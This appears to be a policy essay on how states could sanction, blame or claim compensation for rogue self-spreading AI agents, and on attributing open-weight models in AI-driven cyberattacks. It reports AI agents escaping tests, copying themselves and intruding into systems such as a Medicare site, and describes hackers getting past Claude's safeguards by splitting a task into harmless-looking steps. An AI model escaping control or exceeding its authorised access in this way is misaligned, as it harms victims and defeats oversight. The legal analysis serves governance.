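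This gives developers an incentive to give up control of their code. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that programmers who keep the ability to upgrade their code may expose it to sanctions. People who want to release AI agents might likewise prefer to leave out an off switch, the feature defenders would most want. But leaving it out protects the code but not its author, as Semenov's case shows.

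### Whom could governments list after an outbreak?

An agent that nobody controls would be a worse target for sanctions than Tornado Cash. American listings apply to people and organisations, and an agent is neither. It has no bank account to protect, and it won't stop because Americans are barred from dealing with it. However, the owner of a computer running a copy of the agent can delete that copy, which nobody could do with Tornado Cash's pools.

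| Whom | Could a government list them? | Likely effect on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| People who released the agents | Yes, once investigators know who they are | None, unless they can still switch the agents off |
| A state's officers or units | Yes, as over NotPetya | None, and that state may stop helping |
| A host that ignores warnings | Probably | Could be large if it needs Western banks or suppliers |
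| The developer of an escaped agent | Only in theory | Small, and its customers would suffer |
| The agent itself | No | None |

The case for sanctioning a careless host is stronger than the case for pursuing it under the cybercrime treaties, which don't reach it if no human committed a crime. Executive Order 13694 covers cyber activities with the "purpose or effect" of serious harm, so OFAC might not need to show that anyone intended the harm. It could argue that a foreign host materially assisted the agents by continuing to serve them after several warnings. No court has considered this argument.

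Listing a developer is far less realistic. The American order no longer covers American companies, and an EU listing of OpenAI would forbid every European customer to pay for its products. Listing the foreign publisher of an open-weight model would not affect copies already downloaded, and it could stop defenders from getting the publisher's help. Hugging Face, for example, relied on a Chinese model to analyse the July attack.

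Sanctioning wallets looks more promising, because agents that rent servers need money. OFAC often publishes the wallet addresses of people it lists, and the companies that issue some digital currencies can freeze coins held at those addresses. Circle, which issues the dollar-linked coin USDC, froze the USDC at Tornado Cash's listed addresses in August 2022. Nobody can freeze ether in the same way. If an agent's wallet has no human owner, OFAC has nobody to list, and the money in it probably belongs to the agent's victims. It would then be better for police to seize the money and a court to decide who gets it back.

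Listing a host can also make it harder to remove the agents. An American security firm might need OFAC's permission to do that work for the host, so OFAC would have to issue a licence along with the listing. A private warning with a short deadline would avoid this problem. It might be enough for a host that has seen what happened to Autistici/Inventati, but probably not for one that banks in Russia.

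## Must a state stop harmful agents running on its territory?

A state that knows of harmful agents on its territory should take reasonable steps to stop them. Nearly every government that has published a view accepts this, but they disagree about whether it is a legal duty. The disagreement matters most when a hosting company ignores warnings and doesn't depend on Western banks, because the victim state then has to press the company's government. If that government has broken a legal duty, the victim state may respond in ways that would otherwise be unlawful.

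### From Albanian mines to a UN norm

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice. The court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The court said a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

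This makes the judgment a useful precedent for an outbreak of unknown origin, but it has limits. The court said that a state's control over its territory does not prove that it knew what was happening there. It also ruled against Britain on one point, holding that the British navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the minefield without Albania's permission.

In 2015 a UN group of experts turned the principle into one of 11 voluntary norms for states' conduct in cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), a state should not knowingly let anyone use information technology to commit "internationally wrongful acts" from its territory. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) explains that the experts offered the norms as a way for states to reassure each other. Strictly speaking, only states can commit internationally wrongful acts, so the norm's wording doesn't clearly cover agents that no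 state runs. The experts also asked states to try to keep non-state groups from using their territory in this way, but they were not thinking of software that acts by itself.

A second expert group wrote in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end harmful activity on its territory. The state does not have to monitor all activity on its networks, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm C*. A working group open to all UN members also endorsed the norms that year.

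The next working group finished in July 2025. In its final report, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), states repeated the norm and said they would welcome more discussion of it. They also agreed that voluntary norms do not replace or change binding law, which both sides of the dispute can accept. The legal chapter mentions due diligence only as a topic that states had discussed. Digital Watch reported that some delegations complained during the talks that the text did not adequately reflect the subject, and that several asked to restore wording from joint working papers. The UN report's paragraph on AI mostly concerns people using models to attack others.

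The report's practical parts may be more useful in an outbreak. Under another norm, states should respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks from their territory on another country's critical infrastructure. Since May 2024 the UN has kept a directory of national contact points, which governments can use to send each other technical requests.

A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, replaced the working group in 2026. It held its first substantive session in July and scheduled its thematic groups for 7–11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. On 22 July Switzerland, speaking for 33 states including Brazil, Egypt, Ghana and Canada, proposed state responsibility and due diligence as one of five legal topics for the forum, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The Pacific Islands Forum warned against moving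 too quickly to new binding rules before small countries had the lawyers to apply the existing ones. Russia pressed for new binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that took part. After eleven years, governments had repeated norm 13(c) many times but had not agreed on what it requires.

### Why governments disagree about whether it is law

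No treaty imposes a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace, so the question is whether customary law does. A customary rule arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* collects governments' published positions and shows how they disagree on this question.

Germany, France, the Netherlands, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland are among the states that consider the duty binding. They argue that a state's right to control its territory carries a responsibility for what happens there. Estonia adds that victims would be defenceless without the duty, particularly when they can't prove that a state was behind an attack. The African Union makes a similar point in its 2024 common position.

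The United States says it has not found the state practice or the belief in a legal obligation needed to establish a customary rule. Britain argues that states would not have called the norm voluntary if it were already binding. New Zealand is not yet convinced that such a rule exists, and Canada is still studying the question. Israel warns against borrowing from environmental law, where a government usually controls or supervises the source of the harm, such as a power plant. Most of the internet, by contrast, is private and decentralised, and Israel says national response teams help each other voluntarily.

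Israel's argument is strong for two million infected television boxes but weaker for a company that trains AI models in a few large data centres, because a government could license and inspect those centres much as it does power plants.

The sceptics seem to have the better case for now, judging by the evidence of custom. Supporters cite judgments about mines, pollution and armed groups, not computers. According to the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), over 100 states have published positions on international law in cyberspace, individually or collectively. But the African Union and the EU have 82 members between them, and a shared position paper is weaker evidence of custom than what governments do when another state complains.

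States differ less in practice than in their legal positions. The United States does not accept a general legal obligation to stop harmful activity from its territory, but it says that a state notified of such activity "must take reasonable steps to address" it. China went further in 2021, writing that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for activities that undermine "national security or interests". This wording requires neither serious harm nor a wrongful act. China could cite it against the United States if American agents escaped, and the United States could do the same after an accident at a Chinese laboratory.

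### What would count as a breach

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international legal experts convened by the NATO-accredited centre CCDCOE, gives the most detailed test. The manual is not binding, but several governments rely on it. Under its test, a state is in breach if it knows that someone is using its territory against another state's rights, the harm is serious, and the state fails to take the measures available to it.

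| Element | Widely shared view | Where states differ |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Control of territory does not prove knowledge | Most supporters include what a state should have known; New Zealand would require actual knowledge |
| Serious harm | Physical damage isn't necessary, but Denmark excludes minor disruption | Nobody has fixed the threshold |
| Feasible measures | States owe an effort, not a result, and their capacity counts | Austria requires them at least to inform the victim; Italy sees no general duty to do so |

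Norway says a state is more likely to be at fault for failing to notice an attack if the attackers use well-known, easily detected malware. A government would have a better excuse for missing an agent that changes its method on each machine. Victims would therefore need to send that government specific warnings, with addresses and times, so that it could not claim ignorance.

The Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to prevent attacks. Ireland accepts a limited duty that applies when a state knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend a harmful operation. That duty would not cover a laboratory accident, because an accident is unintended. Costa Rica describes a separate duty to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least reduce the risk, even if the activity causing the harm is lawful. Costa Rica's version fits escaped agents best, but few other governments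 have described such a duty as explicitly.

### Failing to stop an attack is not the same as carrying it out

The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out when conduct counts as a state's own. Article 4 covers state organs, and Article 8 covers people under a state's direction or control. That control must be close. In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that financing, organising and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning their operations did not give the United States enough control (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*).

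They argue that AI changes little here, because neither article depends on whether a person or a machine carried out the act. If a military unit releases an agent, Article 4 applies. Finding a copy of an agent on a government computer is much weaker evidence against the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Tallinn experts considered the fact that an operation came from government systems "usually insufficient evidence" against that state. This caution is even more important with agents that take over any machine they can, since the government may be another victim.

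Peru holds that a state that does nothing about an attacker it could have controlled may become responsible for the attack itself, not just for failing to act, according to EU Cyber Direct's *United States*. In an outbreak, a slow or overwhelmed government would count as an attacker under this approach, which would probably make it less willing to admit that copies of the agent were running on its territory.

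Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm its autonomous cyber weapon causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". This language would not clearly cover a weapon that escaped those parameters, which is the kind that might cause an outbreak. Article 7 of the 2001 articles already makes states responsible when their organs exceed their authority, so a victim might do better under the existing rules.

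### Three situations

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government website. Nobody has suggested that American officials directed the agent, so in law the intrusion was not an act of the United States. Australia can't rely on due diligence either, because the US government is not known to have known of the intrusion while it was happening, and the damage was minor. Australia itself holds that the duty applies only to a state that is aware of a wrongful act and able to end it.

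The result could change if the agent were still disrupting Australian hospitals when Australia warned the United States. Even by its own standard, the United States would then have to take reasonable steps, such as getting the company to shut the agent down. The United States also now knows that agents can escape during tests. If it left such testing unsupervised and a later escape did serious harm, the victim could invoke the duty of prevention that Costa Rica recognizes, though the United States would reject that argument.

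Agents might instead run on rented servers in a poor country. It doesn't matter legally where the person renting them lives. The Netherlands says it may ask a country to shut down servers used in an attack even if no one has shown that a state is responsible. Canada would not expect much of a state that lacked the means to detect the activity, but would expect it to respond once it knew.

Even a poor government can usually pass the warning on to the hosting company. If the company refused to act and the police lacked the skill or legal power to force it, the government would probably have met its duty. The copies would keep running, and no state would have broken the law. The duty is therefore weakest for the countries where an outbreak is most likely to continue. Estonia's position offers a partial remedy, since it lists accepting assistance among the steps a diligent state could take. A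 government that couldn't clean its servers and refused free technical help would be harder to excuse, though no court has said so.

The strongest case is against a state that ignores repeated warnings. Austria gives the example of a criminal group that attacks another country's foreign ministry. The host state knows about the group, but rejects the victim's allegation and refuses to investigate. In Austria's view, the host state has breached its duty, even if the victim can't show that it carried out the attack.

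Rogue agents differ from Austria's criminals because nobody is directing them. The host state could argue that software with no operator can't violate anyone's rights. The victim could partly answer this by citing the Corfu Channel case, since nobody was directing the mines when the ships struck them. But somebody had laid the mines on purpose, and an escaped agent may have no such person behind it. Most governments' positions refer to state and non-state "actors", and it would help if governments said whether an agent counts as one.

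### What the victim may lawfully do

| Response | When it is lawful |
|---|---|
| Ask for a shutdown, or offer help | Always |
| Unfriendly but legal acts, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid | At any time, unless a treaty forbids them |
| Countermeasures | Only against a state that has broken a legal duty |
| Deleting copies on servers abroad | With the other state's consent; otherwise as a countermeasure or, rarely, out of necessity |
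| Armed force | Not for a failure of due diligence, in France's view |

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a victim state takes against another state to make it obey the law. The victim must normally first call on the other state to comply. The measure must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the other state complies. Switzerland says a countermeasure need not involve computers, so a government could suspend an obligation under a trade agreement. France and Denmark also accept countermeasures for failures of due diligence, and the Czech Republic would consider a response to a "manifest" failure.

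Deleting the agents from the negligent state's servers might be the most useful countermeasure, since it removes the harm directly. But the victim state breaks the law itself if it has misjudged the other state's conduct, and one state's breach gives the victim no right to enter servers in a third state.

A victim state cannot take countermeasures against a poor country that has done its best to stop the agents. It might instead plead necessity, which the 2001 articles allow when breaking a duty is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously harm the other state's essential interests. Saving a national hospital network might qualify, but removing a persistent nuisance would not. The court's ruling on the British minesweepers is another reason for caution.

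Most of the Tallinn Manual experts think a state may use force in self-defence if a non-state group launches a large enough cyber attack from a country that is unwilling or unable to stop it. France rejects this view and says the ban on force has no such exception, even when a state is unable to act. Either way, self-defence would be hard to justify if AI agents spread without an attacker behind them.

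The positions of the United States and Britain on due diligence would limit their own options. If due diligence is voluntary, a state does nothing unlawful by ignoring warnings, and the victim can't use countermeasures against it for that. The victim would have to show that the state ran or controlled the agents, which gives it a reason to make this more serious accusation on weak evidence. A binding duty would let the victim make a lesser charge that is easier to prove. That charge would still count as blame under the earlier test, but the accused government could answer it by removing the agents from its servers.

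### Who would pay?

Victims get little money from a due diligence rule after an accident, because a state that did its best owes nothing. A harmed hospital could sue the developer, but it would have to work out which country's courts and law applied and prove fault in a system that few outsiders can inspect. The EU proposed a directive to make such claims easier but never adopted it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks at how other industries handle harm across borders.

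One option is strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove fault. It would suit cases like the Medicare one, where the company is known and can pay. It would also give developers a stronger reason to test carefully, but little reason to admit an escape that nobody had traced to them. It can't help when the person who released the agents is unknown.

A no-fault fund could compensate people harmed by AI agents without first establishing who was to blame. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes did this for people injured by vaccines, including in countries with weak courts. Tran worries mainly that if public money paid for an AI fund, companies would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses, which could also make the companies careless. Tran adds that a slow official response might do less harm in an AI incident than in a pandemic. That is less convincing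 for agents that copy themselves, because every day of delay adds copies.

One compromise is to split the cost of damage between companies and governments, as the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did for nuclear power. Reactor operators bought private insurance for the first $50–65 million of damage, and the federal government covered larger losses. AI developers could likewise buy the first layer of cover and pay into a common fund for the second, with governments covering only what was left. But insurers know who runs a reactor and where it is, and they know neither for a rogue agent. Many insurers also exclude attacks by states, so a dispute over who was responsible could delay payment.

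A fund would be most useful if it paid victims before fault was settled. A government that could compensate its hospitals within weeks would have less need to accuse another state to show it was acting. The fund could also pay for cleanup in poor countries that reported copies of an agent early, which would help countries excused under the due diligence standard.

States have occasionally paid for accidents abroad, as the Soviet Union did after its satellite Cosmos 954 fell on Canada, but no treaty makes them similarly liable for AI. Tran doubts that rival powers will agree on binding rules while they are racing to develop AI. A smaller scheme among a few willing countries and their developers looks more realistic. It could start with the companies that have already disclosed agent escapes, but it would leave out the countries most likely to become safe havens.

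## Would the country that released an open-weight model be blamed?

If an outbreak ran on an open-weight model, some politicians would probably blame the country the model came from, but their argument would usually be weak. The duty to stop harmful agents concerns a state's own territory. A published model could do all its damage from machines in other countries, so an accuser would have to object to the release itself. That argument needs four claims to be true:

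1. Investigators can identify the model.
2. The harm would have been much smaller without it.
3. The publisher could have foreseen the harm when it released the weights.
4. The publisher's government must answer for the release.

An accuser who was 80% sure of each of the four claims, and had no reason to think they were linked, would be only about 41% sure that all four were true.

### Can investigators identify the model?

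An agent that carries its own weights leaves a copy on every machine it infects, so investigators can compare that copy with the weights publishers have posted online. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so an altered copy still resembles the original, while models that different teams trained from scratch don't resemble each other in this way. Investigators could therefore often recognise an altered copy, though heavy retraining or blending several models would make this harder.

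Investigators have less evidence when the model runs somewhere else, as it does with Artex, a program that uses AI agents to break into computer systems. Artex has no model of its own, so its operator connects it to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used Artex against more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks. CrowdStrike found that the group relied mainly on DeepSeek but could not identify the second model the group used, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

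Without the file, investigators can question a running model and compare its answers with those of known models. An operator can make this test unreliable by giving the model unusual instructions. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also makes it unreliable, because the new model learns to answer like the old one without containing any of its weights.

Even a test with a low error rate can produce a false match when there are many candidates. Suppose a test wrongly matches an agent with an unrelated model 1% of the time (an invented figure), and investigators compare the agent with 100 published models. On average they would get about one false match. If the true model also matched, they would need other evidence to choose between two publishers, who might be in different countries.

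The model on an infected machine may also not be the one that planned the break-in. In Anthropic's test on emulated devices, GLM-5.2 spread a different, smaller model, so investigators who found only the smaller one could have named the wrong publisher. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which spent seven months investigating Chinese open-weight models with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that a company can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

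### Did the model make the difference?

Attackers who use Artex seem to prefer Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the attackers' own installations that the FBI examined. The bureau attributed this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible guardrails when the operator describes the work as security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

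The attackers had alternatives, though. In a 30 November alert, the US cyber security agency CISA named four similar tools alongside Artex. It found that such tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets but do not change their methods, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The attacker who stole data from South Korean banks in September used both Artex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*. If one Chinese model had not existed, these attacks might have been slower or more expensive, but many would probably still have happened.

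An agent that has to carry its own weights has fewer models to choose from, since it can't use hosted ones such as Claude and GPT. An accuser would then have to show that the released model was well ahead of other open-weight models when the agents escaped.

That may be true for a few months at a time. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency NIST rated the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, as the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks so far. The committee also cited an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Zhipu's model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its report alone would not be enough to establish this. If agents built on such a model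 began spreading a week after its release, the model probably made a difference. If they began spreading a year later, several other publishers might have released equally capable models by then.

### Could the publisher have foreseen it?

Publishers know that they can't recall weights. Khawam (2026) gives this as the reason export controls work only at certain points, in the legal analysis *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The safeguards that a publisher trains into a model can also be removed. The House committee estimated that stripping them from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power. Some misuse is therefore foreseeable with any capable model, which makes this claim easy to establish if "harm" means harm of any kind.

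The test for blame is harder to meet if the accuser must show that the publisher could have foreseen agents spreading by themselves. Before 2026, a publisher could have said that nobody had shown an open-weight model spreading by itself across a network of varied machines. That defence is weaker since the Toronto group's worm and the self-copying Qwen models. A company that publishes a stronger model in 2027 without testing whether it can copy itself would be much easier to criticise.

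Artex shows how quickly misuse can follow a release. A Chinese engineer using the name Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026, according to the Swedish outlet Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*, and the FBI says attackers were using it by August. On 8 October the engineer closed the project to the public because of the misuse, but thousands of people already had copies. The engineer said the tool was meant to help companies test their security and accepted no responsibility for illegal use, according to Goh's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*. Criminals had for years misused attack tools published by security testers, so the engineer should not have been very surprised, though the same could be said of the makers of many respected security products.

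The US government would find it awkward to accuse Chinese publishers of skipping a safety check. On 4 August the White House told American AI companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

### Does the government answer for the release?

A company's release legally counts as its government's act only if the government directed or controlled it. The House Homeland Security Committee presents Beijing as closely involved. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing power help developers that are losing money. This is good evidence that Beijing wants Chinese models to spread, but much weaker evidence that it ordered any particular release, and no evidence that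 it wanted the models to attack anyone.

The link to the state is even weaker for Artex. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of the tool in November and began selling a professional edition. Microsoft, which tracks the attacks, does not link ThreatBook to them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). ThreatBook has also described Artex as a personal project of one of its engineers, according to *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' work.

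A government that approves each release takes on more responsibility for it. The House committee noted reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did, accusers could treat each release it allowed as its own decision, and the same would apply to Washington if it licensed American releases. Unfortunately, a government that fears blame may therefore prefer not to check models at all.

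### The accusations so far

American officials have mostly accused Chinese developers of copying. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) had been distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called this the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it. The agencies added that it was "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026). Because they alleged government awareness, which is much less than direction, their main charge was against the companies.

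Beijing rejected the accusation, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States not to make unfounded ones, according to Mint's *China Vs Philippines Escalates After Viral Clip*. Beijing is more combative when accused of hacking. On 27 August, after Washington seized domains that it said Chinese state hackers had used, another spokesman, Lin Jian, called the United States the world's "biggest hacking and surveillance empire", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

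Washington has tried to bring in other governments, and before Trump's visit to Beijing in May the State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with their foreign counterparts, as TechRadar reported. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions would be "on the table" for companies that distilled covertly and on an industrial scale, according to Güldoğan (2026), in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*. By mid-October the United States had not put any company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. (Zhipu was on the list already.)

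Washington's charge that Chinese models owe their abilities to distillation from American ones would complicate blame for an outbreak. Beijing could answer that the dangerous skills came from American laboratories. Washington would presumably reply that Chinese companies took them without permission, much as it refused any blame when WannaCry used a leaked NSA exploit.

American restrictions on using Chinese models rest on worries about data security. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, and the Pentagon had already banned them. The department feared that sensitive data might reach China, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026). The department did not hold DeepSeek responsible for what other people do with its models.

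Bessent came closest to blaming the country that released a model. On 9 November French officials accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard of attacks that had switched off refrigeration in supermarkets across France. Three days later Bessent told an audience in Washington, "That was a Chinese model." He gave no public evidence, and a Chinese professor accused the United States of politicising the incident, according to Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*. Nobody had independently confirmed the claim, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026). On 20 November he said that every AI-based attack seen today came from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. That is wrong, since Claude Code helped the attacker in South Korea and OpenAI's own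 agents attacked Hugging Face.

By the earlier test, Bessent's remark about the supermarkets falls just short of blame, because he did not say that the Chinese government had to answer for the model. Many listeners probably heard it as blame anyway. France, which suffered the attack, accused the state it believed had carried it out.

### An American model and a Chinese tool

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers, labelled GTG-1002, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The hackers presented the campaign as security testing and split it into steps that looked harmless. Claude did 80–90% of the work, but only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, shut down the accounts, notified the organisations affected and worked with the authorities, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous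 cyberattacks* (2025).

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese government had backed the hackers. The Chinese embassy in Washington called this "unfounded speculation", and independent agencies had not confirmed it at the time, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

An American product had done most of the work, yet no government is known to have blamed the United States. The reason may be the same as in the Medicare case, since Anthropic could end the misuse and had the logs. The publisher of an open-weight model could not end the misuse and would not have the logs, so it could offer an angry government little besides advice.

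The Artex intrusions at American agencies involved a Chinese tool. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers linked to China were probably behind recent breaches of government systems, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify the report, and the White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Some headlines called the networks classified, but earlier reports had described the CIA material as unclassified, according to The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026). Nobody has publicly established how serious the breaches were.

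Artex's origin helped direct suspicion at China. Officials took its use as an early sign that the hackers were Chinese and have since become more confident, according to the Greek outlet Dnews, citing the *NYT*. It is unclear what else persuaded them.

The use of Artex in an attack is, by itself, weak evidence that Chinese state hackers were responsible. Microsoft has seen both North Korean and Chinese state groups use it. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of which involved Artex, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Park Sang-won, head of South Korea's Financial Security Institute, said the tool's origin does not reveal the attacker because the tool is available worldwide, Realtid reported. Its use points to Chinese state hackers only if they use it more often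 than everyone else does, and this evidence gets weaker as the tool spreads.

Trump has been mild about Chinese hacking. Hindustan Times reported the December breaches together with his remark "We spy on China, they spy on us" and his opinion that the Americans do it better. But he had said this in a Fox News interview on 19 November, before the December report, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'*. He had said much the same in May, after raising cyber attacks with Xi, according to NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them*. These remarks are a fair guide to how he treats espionage, but not to how he would treat an outbreak that had shut down American hospitals.

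| Case | Origin of the AI | Whom the accusers named |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | American hosted model | Chinese state hackers (Anthropic) |
| South Korean banks, September 2026 | Chinese tool and American Claude Code | A man in China, who denies it (CrowdStrike) |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Chinese model, according to Bessent | Iran (France) |
| US agencies, reported December 2026 | Chinese tool | Hackers linked to China (unnamed US officials) |

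In all four cases, the main accusation was against the people suspected of using the AI. Rogue agents have no user to accuse, so the publisher and its home country might be the most visible targets left. Blame for the country of origin could therefore become more common in an outbreak than it has been so far.

### What openness offers

Opponents of restrictions on open-weight models argue that governments should regulate how people use the models instead. *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat one that an American startup had improved, or a version later hosted in Europe. Blame would also be hard to assign if agents running on that European version caused an incident. An accuser could blame China, the United States or the host country, and would probably choose the one it already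 disliked.

Open weights also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face in July. In an outbreak, security teams anywhere could run the model the agents were using and study how it chose its targets. They can also examine an open model before anything goes wrong. NIST, for example, could assess Zhipu's model without Zhipu's permission, whereas outsiders examining a closed model depend on its owner.

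In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies made a similar case in an open letter, writing that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. Most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, but their argument about defence could still be right.

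If Washington held Beijing responsible for agents built on GLM, any government could make the same claim against the United States over agents built on Google's open-weight Gemma models. OpenAI also publishes some open-weight models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration wants to support American open-source AI, and the House committee's first recommendation is to build an American alternative to the Chinese models.

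A country that wants its companies to supply the world's open models would therefore benefit from a narrower rule for assigning blame. The country could criticise publishers that release models without testing whether the models can replicate, or that refuse to help after an outbreak begins. That help matters because a publisher may know its model's weaknesses better than anyone else. Its engineers would probably share what they know sooner if foreign governments were not already blaming their country.

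## Why did Cold War rivals cooperate against hijacking?

Governments that distrusted each other on almost everything eventually agreed that hijackers should be punished. This took more than a decade, partly because the United States had long welcomed hijackers fleeing communist countries.

There were 305 hijackings worldwide between 1968 and 1972, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. They caused 46 deaths, 25 of them in 1972. The American figures below come from the Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975). The foreign figures for 1970 onwards come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011), while those for 1968 and 1969 come from other counts and are only roughly comparable.

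| Year | Attempts on US-registered aircraft | Share that succeeded | Hijackings of foreign aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 22 | 82% | 15 |
| 1969 | 40 | 82% | 45 |
| 1970 | 27 | 67% | 49 |
| 1971 | 27 | 44% | 30 |
| 1972 | 31 | 32% | 30 |
| 1973 | 2 | 1 of 2 | 20 |

Between 1961 and early 1975, 103 hijackers of American planes got where they wanted to go, and 86 of them went to Cuba.

### What the three conventions added

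The Tokyo Convention of 1963 lets the state where an aircraft is registered try crimes committed on board, wherever it is flying. If someone seizes the plane, the country where it lands must help the captain regain control, return the aircraft and let the passengers continue their journey. An early American draft would also have required countries to extradite and punish hijackers, but the final text left this out. The convention took effect only in December 1969.

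The Hague Convention of December 1970 defined hijacking as an offence. It covers anyone on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully takes control of it, or tries to, by force, threat or intimidation (United Nations, *Convention for the Suppression of unlawful seizure of aircraft*, 1973). A country that finds a suspect must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever", a rule lawyers call "extradite or prosecute". The rule doesn't guarantee a trial, since the prosecutors may decide that the evidence is too weak.

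The 1970 Hague Convention on hijacking was a compromise. In 1968 the United States had proposed that no hijacker should receive political asylum. Britain and Denmark objected, as did Algeria and several South American countries with a tradition of sheltering dissidents. Opposition softened after September 1970, when the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine seized several Western airliners and took them to Jordan. The final text allowed a country to refuse to send a hijacker home as long as it put the case before its prosecutors.

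The Montreal Convention of 1971 extended the rule to sabotage, such as planting a bomb on an aircraft or destroying navigation equipment, so it also applied to offenders who never boarded the plane. But like the cybercrime treaties, it covers only intentional acts.

### Why the Soviet Union came round

Communist governments had complained about hijacking long before Washington did. From 1947 people fled Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria in hijacked planes, and Western countries gave them asylum. The United States told Czechoslovakia that no law required it to send one of them back. The Soviet Union nevertheless stayed outside the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency where states were negotiating the rules.

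On 15 October 1970 a Lithuanian father and son, Pranas and Algirdas Brazinskas, seized Aeroflot Flight 244, a domestic flight in Soviet Georgia, and forced it to land in Turkey. They killed a flight attendant, Nadezhda Kurchenko, and wounded other crew members. Turkey returned the plane and the passengers but refused to extradite the two men. Later that month, two students forced another Soviet plane to fly to Turkey.

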